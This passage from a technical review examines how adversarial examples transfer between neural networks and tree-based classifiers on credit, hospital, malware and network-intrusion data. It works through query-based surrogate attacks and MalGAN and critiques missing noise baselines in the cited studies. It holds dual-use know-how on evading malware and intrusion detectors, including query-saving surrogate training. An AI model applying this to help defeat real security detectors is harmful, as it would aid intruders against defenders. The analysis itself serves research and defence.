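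In their 2023 experiments on ordinary neural networks, Simonetto and colleagues found that attacks on credit and phishing data still transferred when the surrogate was trained on a tenth of the target's records, or on other records from the same source. Attackers may therefore not need the target's own training data. The team did not repeat this test with trees as targets, and nobody else has shown the same result for tree ensembles on these datasets.

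### From trees to networks

Attacks generally transferred less well from trees to neural networks. Examples made for the credit forest reduced VIME's recall from 67.1% to 53.4%, while examples made for VIME reduced the forest's recall from 64.6% to 6.5%. The attack made for the forest altered fewer records, but this explains only part of the difference, because VIME's recall fell by 37 points per 100 altered records, compared with 90 points for the forest.

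XGBoost shows the same asymmetry on phishing data. RLN's recall fell by 15.2 points on examples made for XGBoost, while XGBoost's fell by 40.4 points on examples made for RLN. The comparison is almost even because the attack altered 81% of addresses for XGBoost and 84% for RLN.

On hospital data, examples made for the forest had almost no effect on four of the five networks. RLN's recall, for instance, stayed at 77.5%. The exception was TabNet, whose recall fell from 79.7% to 70.6% on examples made for the forest and to 54.7% on examples made for XGBoost.

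The attack itself probably causes some of this asymmetry. The genetic search looks for small changes, and a change that barely crosses a tree's threshold may have little effect on a network's smoother output. The gradient stage, which is available only on networks, is designed to raise the loss and is more likely to use the whole budget. Papernot and colleagues' attack on a single tree had a similar limitation because it made much smaller changes than their attacks on other models.

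Attacks also did not transfer especially well between the two kinds of tree ensemble. On credit data, XGBoost had a recall of 42.1% on examples made for the forest, far above the 10.2% for examples made for VIME. On hospital data, its recall on examples made for the forest was 72.3%, about the same as for examples made for the weakest networks. An attacker targeting a tree ensemble therefore gains little by using this method to make examples for another tree ensemble, and may do better making them for a network.

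### Changing only a few features

An earlier study, *Explaining Deep Learning Models with Constrained Adversarial Examples* (Moore, Hammerla and Watkins, 2019), reported much better transfer from a network to a forest, although its purpose was to explain decisions by telling rejected loan applicants what would have got them a loan. Its method, CADEX, selects the features with the largest gradients and alters only those until the network's decision changes. It can also follow rules, such as only allowing an applicant's age to increase.

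The credit experiment used German records of 1,000 loan applicants and a small network with 15 hidden neurons. The researchers looked for ten different explanations per applicant, each a set of changes to the application that would alter the network's answer, by skipping up to nine of the most influential features. They then tried the altered applications on a forest of 100 trees and repeated the experiment 100 times with different random seeds. On average, 86.1% of the changes that had worked on the network also changed the forest's answer. For 95.2% of applicants, at least one of these changes worked on the forest.

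These percentages include only applicants for whom the network and the forest gave the same answer before the application was altered, whether or not that answer was correct. Without this restriction, cases where the forest already gave the altered application's label would have counted as successes.

The changes were also large. Moore and colleagues allowed five, seven or ten features to change, without a limit on the total distance, and an entire category could change. One rejected applicant was a 27-year-old woman who wanted 3,123 marks for a new car and had been in her job for less than a year. The method found three versions of her application that the network accepted:

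- A loan of about 2,564 marks over a slightly shorter period, with a lower instalment rate, an age of 29 and no current account instead of an overdrawn one.
- An age of 31, a lower instalment rate, four to seven years in her job, ownership of real estate, and a change of sex from female to male.
- Four to seven years in her job, and a used car instead of a new one.

A lender might reasonably prefer an applicant with a longer work history or a smaller loan. In those cases the forest's new answer could be correct, and the application would not be an adversarial example. The 86.1% is good evidence that the network and the forest learned similar patterns from the data, but much weaker evidence that a small, misleading change would fool both. Moore and colleagues did not compare their changes with random changes of the same kind.

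Mathov and colleagues also changed only a few features but had less success. They trained a neural surrogate on each of three tables, covering loan applications, intensive-care patients and Airbnb listings. Their attack changes the feature with the largest gradient, then moves it to the nearest permitted value. If the surrogate still gives the right answer, the attack changes another feature as well. It fooled the surrogate on at least 94% of the 500 records from each table. For Airbnb, where the models predict a price, an attack succeeded if it moved the logarithm of the predicted price by more than 0.75, which is roughly a factor of two in price.

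The table shows how many of these examples also fooled three kinds of tree model. The numbers in brackets are for a second attack, which chose features by their importance to the target instead of by the surrogate's gradient.

| Data | Average features changed | Boosted trees | Random forest | Single tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 2.3 | 38% (44%) | 36% (42%) | 38% (48%) |
| Intensive care | 3.5 | 27% (36%) | 20% (36%) | 24% (61%) |
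| Airbnb | 5.3 | 14% (30%) | 19% (33%) | 21% (32%) |

Using the target's own feature importances helped the attack in every case, most of all against the single tree on hospital data, probably because the attack changed fewer features that the trees never test. But the attacker then needs to inspect the target model, or at least guess which features it relies on, so the numbers in brackets do not measure a purely black-box attack.

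The single tree was not much more vulnerable than the forest to the ordinary attack, but on movement data it was far more vulnerable to small changes in many features. An attack that changes only two or three features has fewer chances to cross one of the many thresholds in a fully grown tree.

The attack on the loan data changed few numerical features per record, but it seems to have changed them a lot. It changed 0.67 of them on average, and those changes added up to an average of 6.71, or about ten units per changed feature. The units are probably standard deviations, because a feature rescaled to run from 0 to 1 could not move that far. Ten standard deviations would be an extreme change to an income or a debt, yet most of these examples still failed to fool the trees.

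## Transfer experiments on malware and network traffic

None of the studies of loans, phishing addresses and hospital records compared the transferred attack with random changes of the same size. One recent study of network traffic made this comparison, and its results differ sharply from those of other security studies.

The detectors in these experiments take lists of numbers as input rather than raw programs or packets, and the attacks alter these numbers. For a malware detector, the numbers describe features of a program, such as its size and how many functions it imports. For an intrusion detector, they describe a flow, which is a series of packets between two machines.

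### A forest that fails at the smallest budget

The most dramatic result comes from Raj, Bastian and colleagues in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. They used ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of 1.2 million network flows from connected devices, each labelled as benign or as one of eleven kinds of attack. They trained a random forest and a neural network on 80% of the flows and tested them on the other 246,283. The paper calls the neural network convolutional, although all six of its hidden layers are fully connected.

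They ran FGSM and 40-step PGD on the neural network and gave the altered flows to the forest. The last row of the table shows the score a forest would get if it labeled every flow "benign".

| Attack and ε | Network's accuracy | Forest's accuracy | Forest's weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.98% | 1.000 |
| FGSM, 0.01 | 95.5% | 26.8% | 0.116 |
| FGSM, 0.05 | 56.1% | 26.6% | 0.112 |
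| FGSM, 0.1 | 49.5% | 26.6% | 0.112 |
| PGD, 0.01 | 85.4% | 26.9% | 0.118 |
| PGD, 0.05 | 45.3% | 26.6% | 0.112 |
| PGD, 0.1 | 28.7% | 28.0% | 0.139 |
| Always "benign" | – | 26.9% | 0.114 |

Under FGSM at ε = 0.01, the network misclassified 4.5% of the altered flows and the forest misclassified 73.2%. Even if the forest misclassified every flow that fooled the network, about 94% of the forest's errors would be on flows that did not fool the network. The changes may still have pointed in a useful direction but been too small to fool the network. By the stricter count, which includes only inputs that fooled the surrogate network, this is a very weak case of transfer.

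### One answer for almost everything

The forest's scores hardly change as ε grows tenfold, and they are close to those of a forest that always answers "benign". The F1 score of a class combines two measures:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the precision, the share of flows assigned to a class that belong to it, and R is the recall, the share of flows in the class that the model labels correctly. The weighted F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores, weighted by class size.

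Of the 246,283 test flows, 66,299 (26.9%) are benign. A forest that labeled every flow benign would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.269 on the benign class, for an F1 of 0.424. Its F1 on every other class would be 0, so its weighted F1 would be 0.269 × 0.424, or about 0.114. The reported score is between 0.112 and 0.118 for five of the six attacks.

This would not be clear from the accuracy alone. A forest that guessed at random in proportion to the size of each class would be right about 23% of the time, but its weighted F1 would also be about 0.23. A forest that labelled every flow "port scan", the largest class, would have an accuracy of 35.8% and a weighted F1 of 0.189. The real forest must still have given a few flows labels other than "benign", often correctly, because its weighted precision under FGSM at ε = 0.01 was 0.73, compared with 0.07 for a forest that labelled every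 flow "benign".

This pattern is strong evidence for disturbance. FGSM also altered the benign flows in the direction that should make a model stop classifying them as benign. This worked on the network, where benign traffic was affected more than any other category. But the totals imply that the forest still classified nearly all the benign flows correctly and misclassified nearly all the attacks. If the network's gradient had transferred, the forest should have made errors on benign flows as well as attacks.

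One passage in the paper conflicts with this reading. Raj and colleagues write that the forest's classification of benign traffic essentially failed, and that its F1 fell below 0.4 in every category except brute-force attacks. They may mean that the benign class's F1 fell, which it would do sharply even if the forest labelled every benign flow correctly. If the forest had stopped classifying benign flows correctly, its correct predictions would have to come from other classes. An accuracy of 26.6% from port scans alone would give a weighted F1 of at least 0.14, which is too high. A table of the forest's predictions for each class would show which interpretation is right.

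*Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS* (2025) reports a similar drop in accuracy, but with the opposite kind of error. A transfer attack reduced a random forest's accuracy from 99.25% to 25.5%, mostly because the forest classified almost all benign flows as attacks. It still recognised 95% of the attacks, compared with 97% before. An intruder would have gained almost nothing from this, except perhaps by overwhelming the defenders with false alarms. The other forest had nearly the same accuracy under attack but missed almost every attack.

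### Why a change of 0.01 may not be small

Raj and colleagues blame the forest's thresholds, which they say create brittle boundaries that a minimal change can cross. They may be right, but two choices in preparing the data could also have made this forest unusually fragile.

The choice of features may have affected these results. The 30 features include the flow's ID, ports and timestamp. The researchers converted each ID to an integer and each timestamp to seconds since 1970, which let the attack change both. In a staged recording, attacks often run at set times and from particular machines, so a forest can learn the schedule instead of what an attack looks like. This might help explain the 99.98% accuracy on clean flows, but it probably doesn't explain the whole collapse. If flows were spread evenly over ten hours, for example, ε = 0.01 would shift a timestamp by less than two minutes,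 and most flows would stay inside the same period.

The scale of the features may matter more. The paper describes ε = 0.01 as 1% of a feature's range, but the researchers scaled each feature by its standard deviation, which a few extreme flows can make very large. If 99% of flows last a hundredth of a second and 1% last two minutes, the standard deviation is about 12 seconds. An ε of 0.01 then allows a change of 0.12 seconds, twelve times the length of a typical flow.

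Many traffic features are this uneven, so a "minimal" change could move most flows far past the thresholds that separate one short flow from another. The forest would then start to treat flows of every class alike. That would explain why one prediction became dominant at the smallest budget and why larger budgets added so little. The network could withstand the same change because 0.01 is also small on the scale of its inputs.

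Raj and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the flows, with standard deviations of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, to imitate natural drift in network conditions. This test could show whether random noise harms the forest as much as changes that follow the neural network's gradient, but they do not report the forest's accuracy on the noisy flows. They only rate the forest as unsuitable when conditions shift and say that the neural network performed best. If noise of 0.01 also cut the forest's accuracy to about 27%, the gradient contributed nothing to the drop.

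### Malware and the 50% line

Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, attacked a forest that detects malware. They took 9,693 training files and 1,195 test files, about half harmless and half malicious, from EMBER2018, a public benchmark for Windows programs. They described each file with 30 summary features, one of them only padding, and scaled each feature by its standard deviation.

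The forest had 200 trees and classified 88.2% of the test files correctly. The surrogate was a small neural network trained on the forest's predictions instead of the true labels, and its accuracy was about 74%. Alevcan and colleagues attacked the network with FGSM and ten-step PGD at eight perturbation budgets.

For each attack, the paper gives the forest's error and a transfer score, which it defines as the forest's error divided by the surrogate's error. The surrogate's error is therefore the forest's error divided by the transfer score, as the table shows for five of the budgets.

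| ε | FGSM: forest's error | Transfer score | Implied surrogate error | PGD: forest's error | Transfer score | Implied surrogate error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18.9% | 0.287 | 65.9% | 16.0% | 0.242 | 66.1% |
| 0.05 | 32.1% | 0.487 | 65.9% | 27.8% | 0.422 | 65.9% |
| 0.10 | 45.4% | 0.688 | 66.0% | 36.2% | 0.549 | 65.9% |
| 0.15 | 52.9% | 0.802 | 66.0% | 43.7% | 0.663 | 65.9% |
| 0.20 | 52.7% | 0.800 | 65.9% | 45.2% | 0.686 | 65.9% |

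The paper reports the forest's error rate on altered files as the attack's success rate, so the figure includes files that the forest already misclassified before they were altered. The forest misclassified 11.8% of the unaltered files, so at ε = 0.01, FGSM added only about 7 percentage points to the error rate and PGD about 4. The paper lists the success rate on clean files as 0, although its formula gives 11.8%.

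Under FGSM at ε = 0.15, this forest used both labels. It recognised 47.5% of the malware, and its accuracy of 47.1% implies that it also recognised roughly half of the harmless files. Its error rose gradually, unlike that of the forest trained on network traffic, so most of these files were not very close to a threshold.

A forest whose answers were unrelated to the true labels would be wrong half the time on these two equal classes. The highest error, 52.9%, is barely above that and far below the 78% that Demontis and colleagues recorded for a forest on handwritten digits. With 1,195 files, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 56%. Random disturbance of the inputs could account for nearly all of this error, and Alevcan and colleagues report no noise baseline to test this.

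### Whether PGD overfits the surrogate

FGSM fooled the forest more often than PGD at all eight budgets, as it did in the experiments on photographs reduced to edges. Alevcan and colleagues attribute this to PGD overfitting the surrogate's peculiarities, much as Hsain and colleagues did for the edge experiments.

The paper's numbers do not support this explanation. If PGD overfitted, it should fool the surrogate more often than FGSM does, but the implied surrogate error is about 66% for both attacks at every budget. A constant error is also implausible because the surrogate was wrong on 26% of clean files, so its error should start near 26% for tiny changes and rise with the budget, which matches the text's description. The most likely explanation is that the calculation divided every result by the same fixed number. In that case, the transfer score is just the forest's error divided by a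 constant, and it can't show whether one attack fooled the surrogate more often than the other.

FGSM's advantage comes partly from making larger changes. The L2 norm of PGD's changes was 21% smaller on average. At ε = 0.15, PGD changed the files about as much as FGSM would at ε = 0.116. Interpolating between the reported results puts the error under FGSM at about 48% for changes of that size, compared with 43.7% under PGD, which narrows the gap from 9 points to 4.

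The same correction removes between two fifths and three quarters of the gap at every budget from 0.02 to 0.15, but none at 0.20, where FGSM's error had already levelled off. Some of the advantage may therefore be real, and overfitting could explain it, but testing this directly would require the surrogate's true error under each attack.

The reported statistical test (p ≈ 0.001) does not show that FGSM would also beat PGD on another forest. It treats the eight budgets as independent observations, although all eight used the same forest, surrogate and files.

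### A measured noise baseline

*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) reports the comparison missing from the other experiments. The study used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used network traffic dataset, and removed duplicate flows before training. It targeted a random forest of 100 trees, an XGBoost model of 300 trees, a convolutional network and a small transformer. Each model classified flows as attacks or benign traffic, with an alarm threshold set so that about 1% of benign flows would trigger it.

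Zaro used a separate neural network as the surrogate to generate FGSM and PGD examples, and also perturbed the same flows using random signs and the same ε. Each procedure altered 14,642 attack flows in each of five runs, with new data splits and newly trained models each time. The table shows the share of altered attacks that each target still detected at the largest budget, ε = 0.5.

| Change | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
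|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 100.0% | 99.9% | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Transferred FGSM | 100.0% | 99.9% | 78.9% | 97.3% |
| Transferred PGD | 100.0% | 99.9% | 75.8% | 97.4% |

The convolutional network missed 24.2% of the attacks altered by PGD but only 3.3% of those altered at random as a baseline, so most of the damage came from the direction of the change. Neither the random changes nor the transferred attacks had any noticeable effect on the trees. This is the clearest evidence available from security data on whether such attacks transfer to trees.

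The surrogate pointed the wrong way, but that was not the only reason the trees withstood the adversarial examples. Zaro also used an exact solver to look for any successful change within the same limits, on up to 200 flows of each kind of attack. At ε = 0.5, the solver proved that at least 98.8% of the flows could not be hidden from the forest by any permitted change, and at least 99.3% could not be hidden from XGBoost, so even a better surrogate could have succeeded on very few of them.

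Zaro had not expected the trees to resist the attack so well, and suggests that many of their splits use features the attack could not change. The attack could change only 42 of the 82 features, mainly those that depend on what the attacker's own machine sends. The study did not check which features the trees relied on.

Several other differences from the experiment of Raj and colleagues could matter as well:

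- Zaro removed flow IDs, addresses, ports and timestamps because they can leak the answer.
- Zaro took logarithms of the features before scaling them, so a few extreme flows no longer made a small ε large. At ε = 0.2, a typical feature could roughly double or halve.
- The alarm threshold was probably very low for the forest, since nearly all benign flows score close to zero. A flow would then escape only if almost every tree called it benign, whereas the forest of Raj and colleagues picked the most popular of twelve answers.

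Nobody appears to have changed these conditions one at a time. But both studies used ordinary random forests with hard thresholds, so thresholds alone cannot explain why one forest collapsed at ε = 0.01 and the other was almost unaffected at 0.5.

Zaro repeated the main experiment on a second collection, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, with three of the four models. Under the strongest adversarial attack with a budget of at most 0.2, the forest still detected 99.8% of altered attacks and XGBoost 99.1%. This robustness is narrow, however, because on the first collection XGBoost detected on average only 40.2% of attacks from a family missing from its training data, and the forest 76.2%.

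### Boosted trees and LightGBM

Most security experiments attack a random forest. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) tested a wider range of tree models, including LightGBM, a boosted-tree system. The study used 6.3 million flows from NF-UQ-NIDS, which combines several traffic collections. It ran eight attacks on a neural network, including FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner, then tested the altered attack flows on fourteen other detectors.

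The paper reports recall on a mixture of 230,879 clean attack flows and 205,224 altered ones. Because more than half of the mixture is unaltered, this figure doesn't show how often the altered flows went undetected. The paper also reports recall on the clean flows alone, so subtraction gives an estimate of recall on the altered ones. The last column of the table lists this estimate, which is accurate to within about two percentage points.

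| Detector | Recall, clean attacks | Recall, mixture | Altered attacks that passed as normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (surrogate) | 92% | 57% | 82% |
| Random forest | 97% | 65% | 71% |
| Single decision tree | 97% | 69% | 63% |
| XGBoost | 97% | 74% | 52% |
| LightGBM | 98% | 87% | 25% |

The same calculation on the average of all fifteen detectors gives 56%, which matches the average that Alatawi reports when comparing defences. (The paper's abstract gives 41%.)

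LightGBM's advantage over the forest is large, but some of it may come from labelling more flows as attacks in general, which would catch more disturbed flows whether or not LightGBM is harder to fool. Its scores on clean data imply that it wrongly flagged about 6% of normal flows, compared with about 1% for the forest.

The forest did slightly worse than the single tree, whereas it did better against small changes to movement data. Averaging across trees probably helped less here because FGSM and PGD, which were among the most successful attacks, can push inputs across thresholds in most of the trees at once.

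These results don't show whether the detectors were fooled by the specific direction of the adversarial changes or would have failed under any change of similar size. Alatawi did not test random changes and does not state the perturbation budgets. The attacks altered only malicious flows, and 82% of the traffic in the data was normal. As on the loan data, a detector that defaulted to the most common answer when its input was disturbed would appear to have been fooled, because it would label the malicious flows normal.

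Li (2026), in *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, also attacked LightGBM, but used a different kind of surrogate, an XGBoost model, to compute the attacks. Li's main question was whether language models that read traffic records as text are easier to fool than ordinary detectors. Li counted only flows that the target had classified correctly before the attack.

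This study's version of PGD estimates gradients by making small changes to the XGBoost model's input. Averaged over five budgets, the attack changed LightGBM's answer on 7.5% of flows in one dataset and 32% to 48% in the other four. Against a neural network, it succeeded on less than 7% of flows in four datasets and 22% in the fifth. This agrees with the experiments on credit and hospital data, where examples made for trees usually transferred poorly to neural networks.

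Li also tried a neural surrogate, but only against the language models, so the study has no results for transfer from a neural network to LightGBM. Alatawi's estimate of 25% is the closest available.

Li also measured a baseline of random changes, although the target was a language model. The attack guided by XGBoost succeeded on 60.7% of flows in one traffic collection and 12.6% in another, while random changes of the same size succeeded on 45.2% and 8.9%. Random changes thus achieved 70% to 75% of the guided attack's success rate, so without the baseline, 60.7% would have looked like strong transfer. When Li presented the same records to the language model in a different text format, random changes worked at least as well as the guided attack.

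### A list of features is not a working file

All these attacks edit numbers already extracted from a program or a network flow. A real attacker has to change the program or the traffic itself, and may be unable to produce the numbers the attack requires.

Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, point out that a program, unlike an image, must still run and do its job after an attacker modifies it. Replacing one instruction or system call with another may crash the program or change what it does, and a modified network packet must keep a valid structure.

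Many security features also cannot be changed slightly. For example, a request to write a file could be changed to a request to read it, which is a different operation, or to a request to write somewhere else, which has a different target. Neither is obviously closer to the original request, so a perturbation budget ε has no natural meaning.

As with loan applications, FGSM could also produce impossible values in the malware experiment. For example, the altered features could describe a file that is partly signed, has 5.3 sections and has a byte histogram whose smallest count exceeds the median. Alevcan and colleagues did not turn the altered features back into programs.

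Raj and colleagues let the attack change all 30 features of a flow, including the number of packets sent back by the other machine, which an intruder does not directly control. They describe the changes as modest adjustments to timing, size and counts that an attacker could plausibly make, but when discussing limitations they acknowledge that the altered flows would correspond to broken packets.

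Zaro measured how common such contradictions are, using eight rules that hold for every clean flow in the test data, such as that bytes per second must equal total bytes divided by duration. Depending on the procedure and the budget, 74% to 93% of the altered flows broke a rule, and the range was already 74% to 81% at ε = 0.05. Zaro then repeated most of the adversarial attacks, recalculating the dependent features after every step. The forest and XGBoost detected almost exactly as many attacks as before, which is unsurprising because the unrestricted adversarial attacks had hardly affected them. Even the repaired flows may not correspond to any real series of packets.

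In one of Li's traffic collections, rounding features such as packet counts to whole numbers reduced the attack's success by 22% to 26% at perturbation budgets of 0.15 or more, but by only 3.6% at 0.05. Li allowed changes only to features that depend on the sender's own behaviour, but did not require the features to be consistent with one another or check whether the altered attack traffic would still do harm.

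Such rules usually make an attack harder. When Demontis and colleagues let the attacker only add properties to Android apps, little of the altered malware got past the forest. Alevcan and colleagues therefore call their own results an upper bound on transfer, but the bound holds only for changes within the budget. A small ε keeps changes to an image hard to see, whereas nobody looks at a program's summary statistics. A malware author can therefore change them much more, as long as the program still works.

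## Attacks through a neural network trained to imitate the target

In most of the experiments so far, the surrogate learned from correctly labelled data similar to the target's training data. Someone probing an online fraud detector may have only a handful of examples, but they can still train a surrogate by sending inputs to the detector and using its answers as labels. The surrogate then learns to imitate the detector, including its mistakes.

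### Building a training set from the target's answers

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* introduced this method against neural networks in 2016. Papernot and colleagues extended it to other kinds of model in the same year, including a decision tree. The target returns only a label, without probabilities. On MNIST, the attack works as follows:

1. Take 100 images that the target did not train on and ask the target to label them.
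2. Train a surrogate on these images and labels.
3. Make a new image from each one in the set by changing its pixels by 0.1, up or down according to the surrogate's gradient.
4. Ask the target to label the new images and add them to the set, which doubles its size.
5. Train a new surrogate on the larger set and return to step 3.

As a formula, the set grows by

Sₜ₊₁ = { x + λ · sign(J[O(x)]) : x ∈ Sₜ } ∪ Sₜ

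Here Sₜ is the set after t rounds, O(x) is the target's label for x, and λ is the step size, 0.1. J[O(x)] has one entry per pixel, which is the rate at which the surrogate's score for that label changes as the pixel gets brighter. The step is similar to FGSM, but the new images are made for the target to label and do not need to fool it.

Papernot and colleagues added two refinements. The first reverses the sign of λ every three rounds. A positive step makes the surrogate more confident of the target's label, and without the reversals an image can take nine such steps in a row, changing each pixel by as much as 0.9. Negative steps move images back towards the points where the surrogate's predicted label changes.

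The second refinement saves queries, which matters if the target's owner limits them or watches for unusual activity. Because the set doubles each round, ten rounds of the plain method need 100 · 2¹⁰ = 102,400 labels. With sampling, the set doubles only three times. After that, each round extends just 400 images chosen at random, and the total falls to

100 · 2³ + 400 · (10 − 3) = 3,600

### How well the surrogates copied each target

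Papernot and colleagues then checked how often the surrogate and the target gave the same label to the MNIST test images. The table shows the percentage of matching labels after nine rounds. By the same formulas, nine rounds took 51,200 queries without sampling and 3,200 with it.

| Surrogate | Network | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Tree | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
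| Network, plain method | 78.0 | 82.2 | 79.7 | 62.8 | 81.8 |
| Network, alternating steps | 89.3 | 89.2 | 83.8 | 61.1 | 85.7 |
| Network, alternating steps and sampling | 82.9 | 83.3 | 77.2 | 48.6 | 82.5 |
| Logistic regression, plain method | 64.9 | 72.0 | 71.6 | 38.4 | 70.7 |
| Logistic regression, alternating steps | 69.2 | 84.0 | 82.2 | 34.1 | 71.0 |
| Logistic regression, alternating steps and sampling | 67.9 | 78.9 | 79.2 | 41.9 | 70.9 |

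With both refinements, the network matched 77% to 83% of the labels of every target except the tree, where it matched 48.6%. Random guessing among ten digits would match about 10%, so the network had learned something about the tree, but it was a poor copy. The logistic surrogates matched only 34% to 42% of the tree's labels.

The paper's conclusion lists the decision tree among the targets that networks and logistic regression can copy effectively, but its experiment section says they can copy every target except trees. The numbers support the experiment section.

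### Why the tree was hard to copy

Papernot and colleagues suggest that the tree was hard to copy because it has no derivative. This can't be the full explanation, since the nearest-neighbour classifier has no useful derivative either, and the network trained to imitate it matched at least 81.8% of its labels.

The new images are a more likely cause. A step of 0.1 can push dozens of black pixels past the tree's near-zero thresholds at once. The tree may then give an almost arbitrary label, and the surrogate is trained on it. The results with alternating steps fit this explanation, since better-placed images don't help much if their labels are close to noise. Alternating steps raised the match rate for every other target, with both kinds of surrogate, but lowered it for the tree both times.

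The queries used to train the surrogate are also poorly suited to a decision tree. A path through the tree tests perhaps ten pixels, but each new image changes hundreds at once, so a change in the label doesn't reveal which pixel was responsible. Changing one pixel at a time would reveal the thresholds more clearly but require far more queries.

Some of the gap comes from the tree's own errors. If a tree classifies 85% of digits correctly, a surrogate that recognised every digit would match the tree's labels only 85% of the time. To match more of them, it would have to learn the tree's particular mistakes.

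Sampling lowered the network's match rate with the tree by 12.5 points, compared with 3 to 7 points for the other targets, so the network apparently needed many labels to imitate the tree. The logistic surrogate's match rate with the tree rose instead, from 34.1% to 41.9%. A linear model can't represent a tree's box-shaped regions however many labels it is trained on, and extra contradictory labels may have worsened its fit.

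These results are for one decision tree that classifies images. A random forest should be easier to copy, because its vote changes in smaller steps and it makes fewer odd mistakes, but Papernot and colleagues did not test one. With tabular data, a step of 0.1 never crosses the threshold of a yes/no feature, so the attacker uses a query without learning anything about that feature.

### The attacks on Amazon and Google

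In the best-known test of this method, Papernot and colleagues uploaded the MNIST training images to Amazon's and Google's commercial machine-learning platforms, which each automatically trained a classifier that was about 92% accurate. The researchers queried these classifiers, trained surrogates on the outputs, altered all 10,000 test images with FGSM at ε = 0.3, and submitted the altered images to both services. The table shows the percentage that each service misclassified.

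| Queries | Amazon: network surrogate | Amazon: logistic surrogate | Google: network surrogate | Google: logistic surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44 | 96.19 | 84.50 | 88.94 |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68 | 95.83 | 91.57 | 97.72 |
| 6,400 | 96.78 | 96.43 | 97.17 | 92.05 |

The two percentages in the paper's abstract, 96.19% and 88.94%, come from logistic regression surrogates. Neural network surrogates did less well with the same 800 queries.

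Unlike the tree's error rates in the 2016 transfer matrix, several of these error rates are well above the 90% expected from random guessing, so disturbance alone is unlikely to explain them.

These results provide little evidence about decision trees. Amazon's documentation revealed that its classifier was a logistic regression model, and attacks transfer especially well between models of that kind. Google never disclosed its model type. The model's accuracy was close to Amazon's, which is consistent with another linear model, and Papernot and colleagues also suspected a simple model but could not confirm it. They retrained Google's classifier with the altered images included. Examples from a new surrogate still fooled it 94.2% of the time after three rounds and 100% after six.

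### Whether a poor copy makes a poor attack

Papernot and colleagues never used their query-trained surrogates to attack the tree. They trained the network in their transfer matrix on the full MNIST training set with the correct labels. We don't know whether the surrogate with the 48.6% match rate would have worked as well, and we can't determine this from the match rate alone.

A surrogate can agree with the target tree on every ordinary input and still produce adversarial examples that never fool it. Suppose two features in a table always rise and fall together, the tree tests only the first, and the surrogate uses only the second. The two models agree on every real record. But the surrogate's gradient with respect to the first feature is 0, so FGSM doesn't change that feature and the tree's answer stays the same.

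Large changes fooled the MNIST tree about equally often whichever model they were made for, so a network that imitated the tree poorly would probably have worked as well as a good imitation. Most of that success would come from the size of the changes and little from the imitation.

The attack's success depends on whether the surrogate predicts the target's output correctly in the region where the attack moves the input. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) shows how much this can matter for a random forest. The data set had 180,000 programs, about 30% of them malware, and recorded which of 160 system functions each program uses. The attack could add functions to a program's list but not remove any.

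Hu and Tan first trained a neural surrogate once, on ordinary programs, and used its gradient to add functions to the malware's function lists one at a time. The forest caught 95.38% of the malware in the test set before these changes and 90.96% after. They attribute the small drop to the surrogate imitating the forest poorly on the altered lists, which after several additions no longer resembled its training data. The stopping rule may also have contributed. The attack ends once a program is classified as harmless, and if the surrogate makes that classification, the change may have been too small to fool the forest.

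Next they retrained the surrogate on the altered lists after every step. The detection rate fell to 46.18% on the altered training programs but stayed at 90.12% on the test programs. The surrogate had learned how the forest treated the altered training lists, but this did not carry over to new ones.

### Surrogates that keep learning

Hu and Tan's main method, MalGAN, adds a second neural network, called the generator, which learns a general rule for choosing additions. In each round, the generator alters a batch of malware, the target labels the results along with some harmless programs, and the surrogate trains on those labels. The generator then adjusts its choices to lower the surrogate's malware scores. The surrogate therefore always trains on the kind of input the attack is currently producing. The table shows the percentage of test malware that each target detected.

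| Target | Same training data: before | Same training data: after | Separate training data: before | Separate training data: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 95.38 | 0.19 | 94.95 | 0.80 |
| Single tree | 93.98 | 0.16 | 91.97 | 2.11 |
| Logistic regression | 92.27 | 0.00 | 91.81 | 0.01 |
| Neural network | 94.89 | 0.00 | 94.40 | 0.00 |

Trees were harder to fool than the other models, but only by a tiny margin in practice. Hu and Tan attribute this to trees having such a different structure from neural networks. When they retrained the forest on the altered malware, the forest detected all of it, but MalGAN brought detection back to 0 after one more pass through the data. They repeated this cycle ten times with the same result.

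These are the most successful attacks on trees by imitation, but the conditions favored the attacker. Hu and Tan set no limit on the number of functions added, so the altered lists may have had little in common with the originals. They also report no comparison with adding the same number of functions at random. If the forest tends to call any program with a long list harmless, random additions might work nearly as well. Finally, they tested only the altered lists, not whether programs changed to match them would still run.

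The method also needs many labels from the target. In the version with shared training data, the attacker had roughly 32,000 malware samples. If the target labels an altered version of each one on every pass through the data, it will have supplied about 1.3 million labels by the fortieth pass, when detection by the forest approached zero. Papernot and colleagues' sampled method needs 3,600 labels.

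*Mal-D2GAN* (2025) adds a detector to the same basic design and attacks eight types of target, including two kinds of boosted trees. In 2017, Rosenberg, Shabtai and their colleagues attacked malware classifiers that track the order in which a program calls system functions. They used a version of the 2016 query method to train a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one item at a time, on the target's answers. The resulting attack evaded both a random forest and boosted trees in most cases, but succeeded less often against the boosted trees.

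### Copying boosted trees from their probabilities

A target that returns probabilities reveals more per query than one that returns only labels, because records near the edge of a class get different scores from records deep inside it. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, used these probabilities to imitate XGBoost and two pretrained table models on two collections of network traffic, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT. N-BaIoT contains traffic from internet-connected devices, some of them infected by botnets. XGBoost was trained on 2,000 records, half of them malicious. A small neural network trained to reproduce its probabilities gave the same answers on about 98% to 99% of unaltered records.

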